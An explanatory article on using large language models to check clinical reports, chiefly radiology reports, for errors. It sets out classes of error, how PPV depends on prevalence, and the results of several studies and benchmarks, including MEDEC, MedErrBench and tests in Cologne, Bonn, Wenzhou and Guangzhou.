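# Quality Control of Clinical Reports by Language Models

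## How a report is checked and what can go wrong in it

Quality control of clinical reports by language models is the use of large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to look for mistakes in medical reports that a clinician has finished or nearly finished. The model flags passages that look wrong. Some systems also propose a correction, or judge whether the report can stand, needs changes or should go back to its author. LLMs add to older checks. In many hospitals a senior doctor reads a junior doctor's report before it goes out, and some departments also run software that searches reports for particular words.

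Most of the evidence comes from radiology. A radiology report is a short text with two main parts: the findings, where the radiologist describes what the images show, and the impression, where the radiologist draws a conclusion and often advises what to do next. Because the same facts often appear in both parts, a careful reader can catch some mistakes without looking at the images, which makes the task suitable for a model that handles only text. Results from radiology probably apply less well to documents that repeat little. The share of reports that contain an error depends heavily on what counts as an error. *RadCoT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates between 2% and 20%, which include both misspelt words and missed critical findings.

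### From dictation to signature

Suppose that a 64-year-old man, a former smoker, has had a cough for six weeks, and his doctor orders a CT scan of the chest. A trainee radiologist reads the scan. An accurate report (the case is invented) would run like this:

> Findings: Spiculated nodule in the right upper lobe, 18 mm. No pleural effusion. Nodule in the left adrenal gland, 22 mm, new since the 2023 scan. Impression: Suspected cancer of the right upper lobe. New left adrenal nodule, possibly a metastasis. Recommend PET-CT and urgent referral to the lung clinic.

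A spiculated nodule has a spiky outline, which is a warning sign for cancer. A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.

The trainee dictates the text, and speech recognition software transcribes "eighteen millimetres" as "80 mm". Such errors are common even in current software. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function* (O’Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eight transcription systems on recordings of 100 surgical case reports. Depending on the system, 30% to 68% of transcripts contained at least one error that changed the clinical meaning and was not obvious on reading. "Nodal metastasis" became "no metastases", and a creatinine value (a blood test of kidney function) of 0.57 became 9.57. One person read all the reports aloud in a controlled setting, so a busy ward would probably produce more errors.

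Human editing removes most speech recognition errors. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes from two American health systems from dictation to signature. The software got 7.4 words in every hundred wrong. That figure fell to 0.4 after a professional transcriptionist edited the notes, and to 0.3 after the physician signed them, but 7.8% of the signed notes still had a clinically significant error. In that study a transcriptionist corrected the text before the physician signed it, whereas many physicians now dictate straight into the record and correct the text themselves.

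A few words account for many of the corrections made to radiology reports. Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, compared trainees' preliminary reports with the approved versions for 78,625 examinations at University Hospital Basel. The words that senior radiologists most often added or deleted were "right", "left", "one" and "none", each about once in every 9 to 14 reports. The reports were in German, where *eine* (one) and *keine* (none) differ by a single consonant, which helps explain the last two. Some changes may only be rephrasing, but a swap between "left" and "right" is unlikely to be a matter of style. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a scoping review of 2026, also lists left/right confusions among the most common speech recognition mistakes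 in radiology.

The department's template adds another problem. It has a prefilled line, "Adrenal glands: normal", and the trainee dictates the adrenal nodule further down without deleting that line, so the report contains both. It is unclear whether templates do more good than harm. In Basel, sections that used them needed about 0.2 word changes per report in the findings, against 2.0 in sections that wrote free prose, but the four troublesome words turned up as often as before. *Structured reporting in radiology*, a 2021 systematic review, includes one study concluding that carefully built templates can help reduce errors and another concluding that prefilled text alone makes no difference to the error rate.

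Next the trainee copies a sentence that was true in the 2023 report, "No change since the previous examination." The best figures on errors in copied text come from outside radiology. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, checked the copied passages in 173 intensive-care notes against orders, medication records and test results. They found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. One note included "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the previous 24 hours. A single reviewer did the checking. The rate may well be lower elsewhere, because intensive-care patients' conditions change by the hour.

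At five in the morning, the trainee mistakenly dictates "left upper lobe" in the impression. Fatigue is an obvious possible cause, but the evidence on it is mixed. *Errors in Radiology*, a 2024 review, cites a study in which major discrepancies between trainees' drafts and final reports rose in the last two hours of 12-hour night shifts. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a 2025 review, quotes figures in which major discrepancies rose from 0.15% by day to 0.23% overnight for MRI and CT angiography, but barely differed for radiographs, ultrasound and ordinary CT (0.13% against 0.14%). *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found no such rise in 8,338 emergency reports from a Shanghai hospital. Seniors there corrected 25.1% of daytime drafts and 21.9% of night-time ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and corrected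 fewer in the second half of a shift than in the first. The much lighter late-night workload may explain part of this, and the correction rate also depends on how alert the seniors are.

Finally, a senior radiologist reads the draft, edits it and signs it. In Shanghai, senior radiologists changed 23.4% of the drafts in ways that could affect treatment or lead to dispute. Wu and colleagues give the examples of missed fractures, missed pneumonia and brain bleeding whose location the trainee had reported wrongly, and a draft can contain such mistakes even when its writing has no errors.

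### Kinds of error

The invented report can go wrong in at least six ways:

| Class of error | Accurate text | Text with the error | Clue in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and typing | Spiculated nodule | Speculated nodule | The word makes no sense here |
| Numbers and units | 18 mm | 18 cm | Far too large for a nodule |
| Laterality (wrong side) | Right upper lobe | Left upper lobe, in the impression only | The findings place it on the right |
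| Contradiction between findings and impression | No pleural effusion | Small pleural effusion, in the impression | The findings rule it out |
| Omission | Adrenal nodule in both parts | Adrenal nodule in the findings only | The impression lacks it |
| Unsuitable recommendation | PET-CT and urgent referral | Repeat CT in 12 months | Too slow for suspected cancer |

The classes of error overlap. For example, a wrong side in the impression is also a contradiction, so researchers have to choose a class for it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, have a separate class for laterality errors, which also includes mistakes such as writing "medial" for "lateral" when describing torn knee cartilage. Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, count a differing location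 as a discrepancy between findings and impression. Li and colleagues class unsuitable advice as an interpretation error, such as when the impression suggests "observation" for a large lung mass.

Of these terms, "omission" varies most in meaning. For Wang and colleagues, it is a finding that the impression leaves out, or a diagnosis in the impression with no matching description in the findings. Salam and colleagues mean words missing from the impression, or added to it, that alter the meaning. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the class includes both missing critical findings and unsupported ones, such as a uterus in the abdominal CT report of a male patient. Grattan and colleagues, working from the whole medical record, count anything that happened to the patient but is missing from the note. Detection rates for omissions therefore can't be compared directly across these studies.

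The mix of errors also varies with how people collect them. For *RadCLARE*, Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025) had experts check 1,000 Chinese reports, and 310 of the 506 errors they marked were spelling mistakes. Li and colleagues used a quality-assurance archive in which staff in Beijing had recorded errors during routine work and peer review. Only 180 of its 1,170 errors were typographical, and interpretation errors were the largest group at 310. The difference probably arises because experts with a marking scheme record every error they find, while staff record the ones that matter to them.

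### Text-internal errors and source errors

All six examples in the table are text-internal errors, which a reader can spot from the report alone. A source error is a mismatch between the report and what it describes, such as the image, the consultation or the patient's record.

An error about which side a finding is on may or may not be visible in the text. If the trainee puts the nodule on the right in the findings and on the left in the impression, anyone who reads both parts can see the conflict. If the trainee writes "left" in both parts, the report is consistent but wrong, because the nodule is on the right. No checker that sees only the text can find this error, and neither can a senior radiologist who reads the report without opening the images. Models that draft reports make the same mistake. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (2026) assessed a model that writes chest X-ray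 reports directly from the images. A radiologist reviewed 100 sampled cases and noted some in which the side of the finding did not match the image.

A reader can tell from the text alone that the copied sentence in the invented report is false, because "No change since the previous examination" contradicts "new since the scan of 2023". But if the trainee had overlooked the adrenal nodule, the report would contain no contradiction, and only the scan could show the error.

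The errors a checker can find also depend on which documents it receives. In *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*, Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared X-ray reports from three Taiwanese hospital branches with the doctors' orders. If the order is for a left knee and the report describes a right tibia, something is wrong, even if the report is internally consistent. This comparison reveals some source errors but not all. The researchers recorded ambiguous cases as free of error, because only the image could have settled them.

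A reader may see that a report contains an error without knowing how to correct it. By convention a lung nodule measures at most 30 mm, so "nodule, 80 mm" should raise suspicion, but the reader can't tell from that phrase that the trainee said eighteen. O'Kane and colleagues found the same problem when they had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, correct the raw transcripts of one speech system. The model resolved 51 of 89 clinically significant errors. It changed the non-existent drug "flucocytosine" to flucloxacillin, which fitted the infection described in the case report. Wrong figures were harder to correct. The model left a "6%" that should have been "60%", since either number made a plausible sentence. It also introduced four new significant errors, in one case by changing "malformation" to "malignant".

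### How software checks a report

The oldest automatic checks are keyword rules. A program searches the report for "left" and "right", compares the result with the order, and passes any mismatch to a person. This works for a single X-ray of a single limb, but it can fail when one report covers several examinations. Weng and colleagues give the example of an order for a chest X-ray and a left shoulder X-ray. A fractured right collarbone is a valid finding on the chest image, which shows both collarbones, but an impossible one under the heading "left shoulder". Their own rule-based program therefore used a dictionary of which bones can appear in each examination, so that "knee" allowed femur and tibia while "chest" allowed ribs and collarbone. It still failed on individual writing habits, such as "genuvarum, Rt." for a bow-legged right knee, until a radiologist wrote an exception by hand. Crude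 rules also raise many false alarms. In a study of 898 reports that Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, 64% of the flags from a commercial laterality tool were false.

Trained classifiers came next, which are smaller language models that learn one task from labelled examples. RadCLARE, the system of Pan and colleagues, starts from BERT, a model with 110 million parameters (tiny by current standards), and continues its training on about 1.4 million radiology reports. The developers swapped, dropped or inserted words in correct reports and trained the model to restore the original. It can therefore correct "left lung business" to "left lung upper lobe" ("business" and "upper lobe" sound alike in Chinese). A second component uses a database of valid and invalid combinations to catch errors such as a prostate in a woman's report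 or an MRI term in an X-ray report.

A classifier of this type is fast and can run on the hospital's own computers, but it detects only the kinds of error that its makers thought of, and it can rely on words unrelated to the error. Weng and colleagues trained ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, on reports in which they had swapped left and right. They then took 44 of its confident wrong answers and listed the five words that had most influenced each. Fewer than half of those words were related to laterality, and the rest included "otherwise" and "obvious".

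A large language model needs no task-specific training; the user describes the task in ordinary language instead. Salam and colleagues told their models to act as a radiology specialist, listed five types of error and a catch-all sixth, and asked for a brief table of everything found. Li and colleagues also set the order of the checks, modelled on how a radiologist reviews a report. The model first checks anatomy and side, then measurements and units, then whether the sections of the report agree with one another. It next compares the findings with the impression, looks for missing structures or missing follow-up advice, and finally checks terminology. This last step is close to terminology standardisation, which replaces varied wording with agreed terms while keeping the clinical meaning. Weng and colleagues used GPT-4o to standardise terms before applying their rules, so "genuvarum, Rt."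 was changed to "right knee" before the dictionary lookup.

A full check has five steps, though few systems perform them all. Take the draft with "left upper lobe" in the impression. The model first has to detect that the report contains an error. Second, it has to locate the error, so that the radiologist doesn't have to reread the whole text. Li and colleagues gave their models credit only if they named the right type of error and put it in the right sentence or the one next to it. Third, the model should explain that it flagged the error because the findings place the nodule on the right. Fourth, it may propose a correction, here "right upper lobe", though the text shows only that one of the two statements is false, and the mistake could just as well be in the findings. Finally, a reviewer can accept a report as it stands, ask for a revision if the error is a single wrong side, as it is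 here, or reject the report and have it redone if the findings plainly belong to another patient.

*A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks radiology reports in several passes. A small, cheap model first removes headers, dates and technical notes, which had caused false alarms in earlier attempts. A stronger model lists possible errors in the remaining text. In a separate pass, it reviews that list and discards whatever a radiologist would consider normal usage. A human reviewer then sees each remaining flag beside the report, with the model's reason, and accepts or rejects it with one click.

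Those reasons can be persuasive. In a study by Wang and colleagues, three radiologists rated the explanations of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 4.57 out of 5 on average. However, they were judging a text-only task, and a good explanation of why two sentences conflict does not show which one matches the scan.

In Kim and colleagues' design, a human gives the formal verdict only on the reports that the model flags. The rest go through without further review, so in practice, leaving a report unflagged amounts to accepting it.

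### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Three quantities describe how well a checker performs. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of erroneous reports that it flags. Specificity is the share of error-free reports that it leaves unflagged. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that point to a real error, and it most directly affects the radiologist who reviews them. The PPV also depends on prevalence, the share of all reports that contain an error, which is a property of the hospital rather than the checker.

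Take a checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10,000 reports of which 1% contain an error. There are 100 erroneous reports, and the checker flags 90 of them and passes 10. There are also 9,900 error-free reports, and it wrongly flags a tenth of those, which makes 990 false alarms. Of 1,080 flags in all, 90 are right. Now let the prevalence be 4.6%, the figure that Wang and colleagues found when two senior radiologists read 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming (4,431 had at least one text-internal error):

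| | 1% prevalence | 4.6% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an error | 100 | 460 |
| Errors caught | 90 | 414 |
| Errors passed | 10 | 46 |
| False alarms | 990 | 954 |
| PPV | 8.3% | 30.3% |

The checker is the same in both columns. In the first a radiologist dismisses eleven false alarms for every real error, in the second a little over two. As a formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

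When errors are rare, raising the specificity can improve the PPV far more than raising the sensitivity. At 1% prevalence, perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV only from 8.3% to 9.2%. To make half of the flags correct, with sensitivity still at 90%, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.1%. The PPV also depends on prevalence, and the original checker reaches 90% on a test set in which half the reports contain an error. Kim and colleagues object to tests with errors that researchers insert on purpose, partly because errors are then far more common than in everyday work, which makes the PPV look better than it will be in use. Li and colleagues, whose test set had errors in three-quarters of its reports, used the formula to calculate the PPV at lower error rates. With a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 91%, the PPV is 14.5% if 2% of reports have an error and 67.6% if 20% do.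 On everyday reports, Kim and colleagues measured a PPV of 6% for the simplest system they tried, and Wang and colleagues measured 90% for Qwen3.

False alarms waste time, but the more dangerous mistake is a false acceptance, which means passing a report that a competent clinician would have changed or sent back. In the worked case there are 10 false acceptances at the lower prevalence and 46 at the higher. These are only 0.1% and 0.5% of the reports that the checker passes, mostly because errors are rare to begin with. At the lower prevalence, a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of the reports.

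The count also includes only errors that the people who set the correct answers could see. The two senior radiologists in Kunming read the report texts without the images or the patients' records. If a report had put a nodule on the wrong side throughout, they would have labelled it error-free, and a model that passed it would have been marked correct.

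## Tests on prepared reports whose errors are known

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting the errors themselves. They put mistakes into some of a set of checked reports and give the whole set to a model without saying which ones they altered. Since they have a list of the planted errors, they can count how many the model finds and how often it raises a false alarm on the unaltered reports. Radiologists can read the same set for comparison.

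In an early test that many later studies cite, Roman Gertz and colleagues at University Hospital of Cologne gathered 200 X-ray, CT and MRI reports and put 150 errors into 100 of them, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024). The errors included omissions, insertions, misspellings, and confusions of left and right. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, found 124 of the 150, or 82.7%. Two senior radiologists found 89.3% on average. Two fully trained attending radiologists and two residents still in training averaged 80.0%.

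GPT-4 was also faster than the fastest radiologist and cost less per report than the cheapest. Shen, Wu and colleagues, in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, quote reading times of 3.5 seconds per report for GPT-4 and 25.1 seconds for a human. The claim that GPT-4 "matched" radiologists is harder to judge. The best senior radiologist found 94.7% of the errors and clearly beat the model. On average, the two senior radiologists found only ten more errors than GPT-4, and a test of this size can't show whether so small a difference is real.

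### One model, very different scores

GPT-4 runs on OpenAI's servers, and many hospitals are not allowed to send patient data there. Salam and colleagues therefore compared two OpenAI models with two open ones, Llama 3 from Meta and Mixtral from Mistral, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. Radiologists in Bonn wrote 120 reports modelled on real ones. A trainee then put 397 errors into 100 of them, between two and seven per report. GPT-4o found 88% of the errors, GPT-4 83%, Llama 3 79% and Mixtral 73%. The open models took about 6 seconds per report and the OpenAI models about 13.

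The four models together found 88% of the numerical errors, 73% of the discrepancies between findings and impression, and 70% of the interpretation errors. Spotting some interpretation errors requires the scan, or at least a good deal of medical knowledge. Discrepancies can be detected from the text alone, but GPT-4o, the best model overall, still missed about a quarter of them.

Each of the four models checked the 20 error-free reports, and only one of these 80 checks produced a false alarm. Llama marked as wrong a correct statement that a spinal fusion reached the vertebra S1, and proposed L1 instead. This result probably makes the models look better than they are, because Salam and colleagues did not count suggestions for improvement, such as Mixtral's advice to give the size of a kidney stone in centimetres, which a radiologist would still have to read. Twenty reports are also too few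 for a reliable rate. A model that wrongly flags one error-free report in ten would still have about a 12% chance of raising no false alarms in 20 reports.

Planted errors may also differ from those radiologists actually make. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) used real errors instead in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*. They started with 4,480 reports from a Wenzhou hospital, all with a record of later changes, and ended up with 1,363 reports containing 1,551 errors. They tested eight models on 1,263 of these reports. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons in writing before it answers, found 89% of the errors, and GPT-4 found 65%.

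The researchers reserved a second set of reports for comparing the model with people, 100 with a total of 120 errors and 100 without any. DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of the errors, two junior radiologists averaged 80%, and two senior radiologists averaged 78%. Doctors from other specialties found 66%, and non-doctors found 38%. DeepSeek-R1 had a false-alarm rate of 3%, compared with 1% for the junior radiologists and 0% for the senior ones. The differences between the model and the radiologists could all be due to chance.

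DeepSeek-R1 found 28 of the 29 location errors in this second set, but only 10 of the 19 additions (words that should not be in the report). Additions were also its weakest class in the larger set, though it found 81% of them there. Some of the errors it missed were sentences left over from a template for a normal examination, like the line "Adrenal glands: normal" in the invented report.

Several features of the Wenzhou test favour the models. The researchers removed reports with errors that only the images could confirm and reports in which a radiologist had corrected a misdiagnosis, so the test leaves out most source errors. DeepSeek-R1 helped to prepare the answer key by pointing out possible errors, which a senior radiologist then accepted or rejected. Errors that the model missed were therefore less likely to get into the key, which gives it an advantage over the other readers. The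 team also refined its prompt on 100 reports from the larger set, which may be one reason the model scored higher on that set than on the second.

The same model did much worse at first on emergency reports. Shen and colleagues, in Guangzhou, planted 127 errors in 100 of 200 such reports. Given only a description of the task and the error types, DeepSeek-R1 found 51.2% of the errors, xAI's Grok 3 found 48.0%, and GPT-4o found 33.1%. For a smaller set of 100 reports with 64 errors, the researchers then added six example reports to the prompt, one without errors and five with errors and explanations. DeepSeek-R1's detection rate on this set rose from 60.9% to 84.4%, while Grok 3's rose only from 53.1% to 56.3%.

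Most of DeepSeek-R1's improvement came from a few classes of error. It found 3 of the 12 omissions without examples and all 12 with them. The prompt described an omission chiefly as a positive finding that the impression does not mention. Radiologists often leave minor findings out of the impression on purpose, so the examples may have helped by showing which omissions the researchers counted as errors. Examples did not improve the detection of wrong sides, where the model found 17 of 18 errors without them and 16 of 18 with them. Even with examples, it missed four of the eight insertions, which fits the result for additions in Wenzhou. All these classes are small, so detecting one more error changes the percentages considerably.

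Twelve radiologists also took part, six for each version of the prompt. In the group compared with the improved version, the two seniors found 93.8% and 84.4% of the errors, the two attendings about 70%, and the two residents just over 50%. DeepSeek-R1 therefore matched one of the seniors and found far more errors than the residents. It was slow, at 92 seconds per report without examples, though the fastest radiologist took 109.

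The false-alarm figures from Guangzhou are less consistent. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek-R1 raised a false alarm in 16.5% of the reports in the first set and 4% in the smaller set. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop, so the two sets, or the way false alarms were counted, may have differed in a way that affected the rate.

It is unclear whether real errors are harder to find than planted ones. In Wenzhou, DeepSeek-R1 found a larger share of the planted errors in a set of English reports (94%) than of the real errors in the Chinese ones, but the language differed too. By contrast, when Shen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 reports that had failed quality control at two other hospitals and 50 that had passed, it found 95% of the 60 real errors in them.

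Three of these tests used GPT-4o, which found 88% of the errors in Bonn, 76% in Wenzhou and 33% in Guangzhou. The tests differed in their prompts, the errors and the number of errors in each report. Language can't fully explain the different rates, because the reports from Wenzhou and Guangzhou were both in Chinese. A detection rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and test set, and a hospital can't assume that it will get the same rate on its own reports.

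### Impossible findings

Many of the errors in these tests were slips of wording, number or side. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, looked at errors that could lead to harm, including some that a reader can recognise only by knowing how the body works. They took 256 reports from routine practice, translated them from German into English, and made four altered copies of each, 1,024 in all. Every copy had one error:

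- A finding in the wrong place, such as a lesion in the left frontal lobe of the brain instead of the right.
- A statement that is physically impossible or makes no sense. One report mentioned calcifications in three brain structures, and the altered copy had "metal calcifications".
- A contradiction that affects the diagnosis or the stage of a disease. In one case the impression described a lung cancer as progressive although the findings showed it to be stable.
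- An unsuitable recommendation, such as an urgent CT scan of the lung arteries after a chest examination with no acute findings.

Two radiologists checked that each error was plausible and could have clinical consequences. The models first had to say whether the report contained an error and then which of the four types it was. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of the altered reports and Llama 3.3 flagged 54.0%. The detection rates for GPT-4.1 were:

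| Type of error | CT | MRI | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding in the wrong place | 81.7% | 49.0% | 79.2% |
| Impossible statement | 46.2% | 33.7% | 47.9% |
| Diagnostic contradiction | 88.5% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | 72.1% | 79.8% | 85.4% |

Across all 256 reports, GPT-4.1 flagged about 41% of the impossible statements, 68% of the misplaced findings, and just under 80% of both the contradictions and the unsuitable recommendations. The 41% may overstate its detection of impossible statements. When it flagged a CT report containing one, it named the right type of error only 35% of the time, so some of the flags may have been for something else in the report. It both flagged and correctly classified 16% of the impossible statements in CT reports and 9% of those in MRI reports.

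Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues ran the models only on altered reports. A model that flagged everything would have scored 100% for detection, and the results don't show how many error-free reports GPT-4.1 would have flagged. The low scores are therefore hard to interpret. The model may have lacked the information that calcifications contain no metal, or it may have detected the odd phrase but classed it as a translation or dictation error and not flagged it.

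Some of the misplaced findings may have been impossible to detect from the text, because swapping the side of a brain lesion creates a source error if the report mentions the side only once. This could help explain why GPT-4.1 found only about half of the misplaced findings in MRI reports, whereas DeepSeek-R1 found nearly all the location errors in Wenzhou and Guangzhou. In Guangzhou, an error counted as a location error only if the findings conflicted with the impression. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues instead attribute the gap between CT and MRI to the more standardised anatomical terms in CT reports.

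No radiologists read the altered reports for comparison. The paper compares its best result, 81.2% for detecting and classifying unsuitable recommendations in X-ray reports, with a rate of 82.7%, which it attributes to human radiologists in a Cologne study. That rate was GPT-4's score in the study, and the radiologists' averages were 80.0% and 89.3%.

The researchers also ran each model only once and did not try to improve the prompt. In Guangzhou, six examples raised DeepSeek-R1's score by more than 20 percentage points, so a better prompt might have made a large difference here too. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that earlier improvements from better prompts, or from training a model for the task as Sun and colleagues did in 2025, were for surface-level errors rather than errors that require medical reasoning.

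They describe the weakness as a fundamental limitation of current LLMs, because GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 showed the same pattern. Two models are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as neither reasons at length before answering. *MEDRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) measured how much such reasoning helps in finding medical errors in cases from Japanese licensing examinations. Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without reasoning, identified the sentence containing the error in 72.5% of the faulty texts with it and 48.0% without it. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model that reasons, identified it in 83.7%, and GPT-4.1 in 52.6%. These were other kinds of error, so the results do not prove that a newer model would recognise "metal calcifications" as nonsense. But they make it doubtful that GPT-4.1's scores represent a limit for LLMs in general. The model was also more than a year old when those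 scores were published in June 2026.

### Clinical notes and medical knowledge

Outside radiology, the most widely used test set is *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), which contains 3,848 texts, each either correct or with exactly one error. The error may be in the diagnosis, the management, the treatment, the choice of drug or the organism that caused an infection. There is no category for facts missing from a note. The three subtasks are to decide whether a text has an error, give the number of the sentence that contains it, and write a corrected sentence.

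Most of the texts are not hospital notes. The larger part, 3,360 texts, comes from examination questions for doctors. Annotators with medical training wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into the description of the case. One of these cases runs roughly as follows (shortened, and with a wrong answer chosen here from the options in the original question):

> A newborn boy weighing 4,670 g is delivered after a long labour. He has swelling and tenderness over the left collarbone and moves his left arm less than his right. An X-ray confirms the diagnosis. Surgical fixation is performed.

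For the first subtask, the model should answer that the text has an error. For the second, it should give the number of the last sentence. For the third, it should replace the operation with the right answer to the examination question, pinning the baby's sleeve to his shirt.

No other sentence in the text contradicts the operation. The side is the same throughout, the X-ray has confirmed an injury, and surgeons do treat some broken bones with fixation. A checker that only compared the sentences with one another would therefore miss the error. Finding it requires knowing that a newborn's broken collarbone heals by itself if the arm rests. Another MEDEC example gives a diagnosis of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, for a patient with a double apical impulse (a heartbeat that a doctor can feel twice at the chest wall). The correct diagnosis is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening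 of the heart muscle, and again the error can be found only with medical knowledge. The nearest equivalent in the invented radiology report is the advice to repeat the CT in 12 months.

The other 488 texts are closer to hospital work because they come from real patient notes in three University of Washington hospital systems. Medical students altered half of them, and each error had to contradict at least two other passages in the note, so a careful comparison should reveal it. These notes make up about a third of the 925 texts in MEDEC's test set. The overall score therefore mostly measures medical knowledge and, to a lesser extent, consistency checking. Models may also have seen some of the examination questions during training, as the collection they come from has been public since 2020.

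In the first tests by Ben Abacha and colleagues, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correctly judged whether a text contained an error 70.2% of the time. ChatGPT was right 48.1% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Two doctors, who read 569 of the texts, were right 79.6% and 71.6% of the time.

Later researchers improved on this by changing what they gave the model to read, or by using several models together. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, searched the MEDEC training texts for the ten cases most similar to each note and added them, with their correct answers, to the prompt. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuards*, gave each note to two copies of a model, which separately decided whether it had an error and gave their reasons and confidence. If they disagreed, a third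 copy was given both sets of reasons and made the decision. The same procedure then located the error. With ByteDance's Doubao 1.5, the method raised the share of correct decisions from 69.6% to 77.0%.

| Reader | Correct on whether there is an error | Correct sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4.1 with ten similar cases | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5 with ten similar cases | 74.1% | 69.8% |
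| Doubao 1.5 with MedGuards | 77.0% | 71.6% |
| First doctor | 79.6% | 65.9% |
| Second doctor | 71.6% | 66.8% |

The best systems thus scored between the two doctors in deciding whether a text contains an error and slightly above both in locating it. The doctors did not read all the texts, so small differences mean little. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes MEDEC in a suite of 30 medical tests for 61 models, among them newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Those two and GPT-5.1 ranked highest overall, but the rankings combine many different tasks, so a high rank is only indirect evidence that a model is good at finding errors.

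GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 have similar scores in the table but make very different mistakes. The results that Ahmed and colleagues give for each type of error imply that GPT-5 flagged about 95% of the texts with an error and about 48% of those without one, while GPT-4.1 flagged 67% and 21%. GPT-5 would therefore miss far fewer errors but give its users more than twice as many false alarms. If only 1% of notes had an error, about 2% of GPT-5's flags and about 3% of GPT-4.1's would be right. The similar cases in the prompt reduced false alarms, since GPT-4.1 flagged 27.7% of the error-free texts without any examples.

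Iwase and colleagues found the same tendency with a version of Qwen3-32B that they had trained to find errors. On English texts from MEDEC, it located the erroneous sentence in 90.6% of the texts that had one, compared with 76.7% and 64.6% for two physicians. But it correctly judged whether a text contained an error only 62.0% of the time, compared with 81.3% and 68.9% for the physicians, because it raised more false alarms.

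They also calculated what a checker would score if it answered "error" every time. Their measure was F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV in one number between 0 and 1. On the 663 Japanese texts, 55% of which had an error, this checker scores 0.713. A high F1 on a set with many errors is therefore weaker evidence that a model can detect them. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model, scored 0.795. GPT-4.1 scored 0.658 and MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, scored 0.603, both below that baseline.

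Some false alarms in these sets are debatable. One English text, marked correct in the answer key, describes a woman with weak shoulders and a rash around the eyes. Doctors diagnose dermatomyositis, an inflammation of muscle and skin, "after labs are drawn", but the only results given are two normal routine tests. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both flagged the sentence containing the diagnosis and added raised muscle enzymes, which are typical of the disease. A doctor might well have asked for the same evidence before accepting the diagnosis.

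The Japanese set also covers types of error that MEDEC does not, such as mistakes in taking a patient's history. In one case, an 80-year-old woman with advanced lung cancer tells the doctor that she wants to end it all, and the doctor asks about her physical symptoms. The correct reply invites her to say more about her feelings. GPT-5 located all the errors in the choice of drug but only 45.5% of those in history taking. Language models wrote and screened the texts. A medical student inspected their quality, but clinicians did not check every case, and some of the answers may be wrong.

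*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains test sets in English, Chinese and Arabic, built mostly from examination questions, and extends the five MEDEC categories to ten. The new categories cover the interpretation of laboratory values, physiology, histology (the study of tissue under the microscope), anatomy and epidemiology. A laboratory error, for example, is reading a normal long-term blood sugar value of 5.2% as diabetes. Clinicians checked every case. In the English set, 7.5% of the texts had the wrong label, usually because someone had confused management with treatment. In the Arabic set, clinicians found problems in about 12% of the data, including outdated procedures and clinically inappropriate corrections. The team corrected the problems found in the review. Test sets without such a review probably contain similar faults, which cause models to be marked wrong for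 correct answers.

Doubao 1.5 was the most accurate at deciding whether a text had an error on the English and Chinese sets, with 77.9% and 75.0% correct, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate on the Arabic set, with 71.1%. Many models were much worse at locating the error. On the Chinese set, GPT-4o scored 63.0% for the decision and 20.5% for the location.

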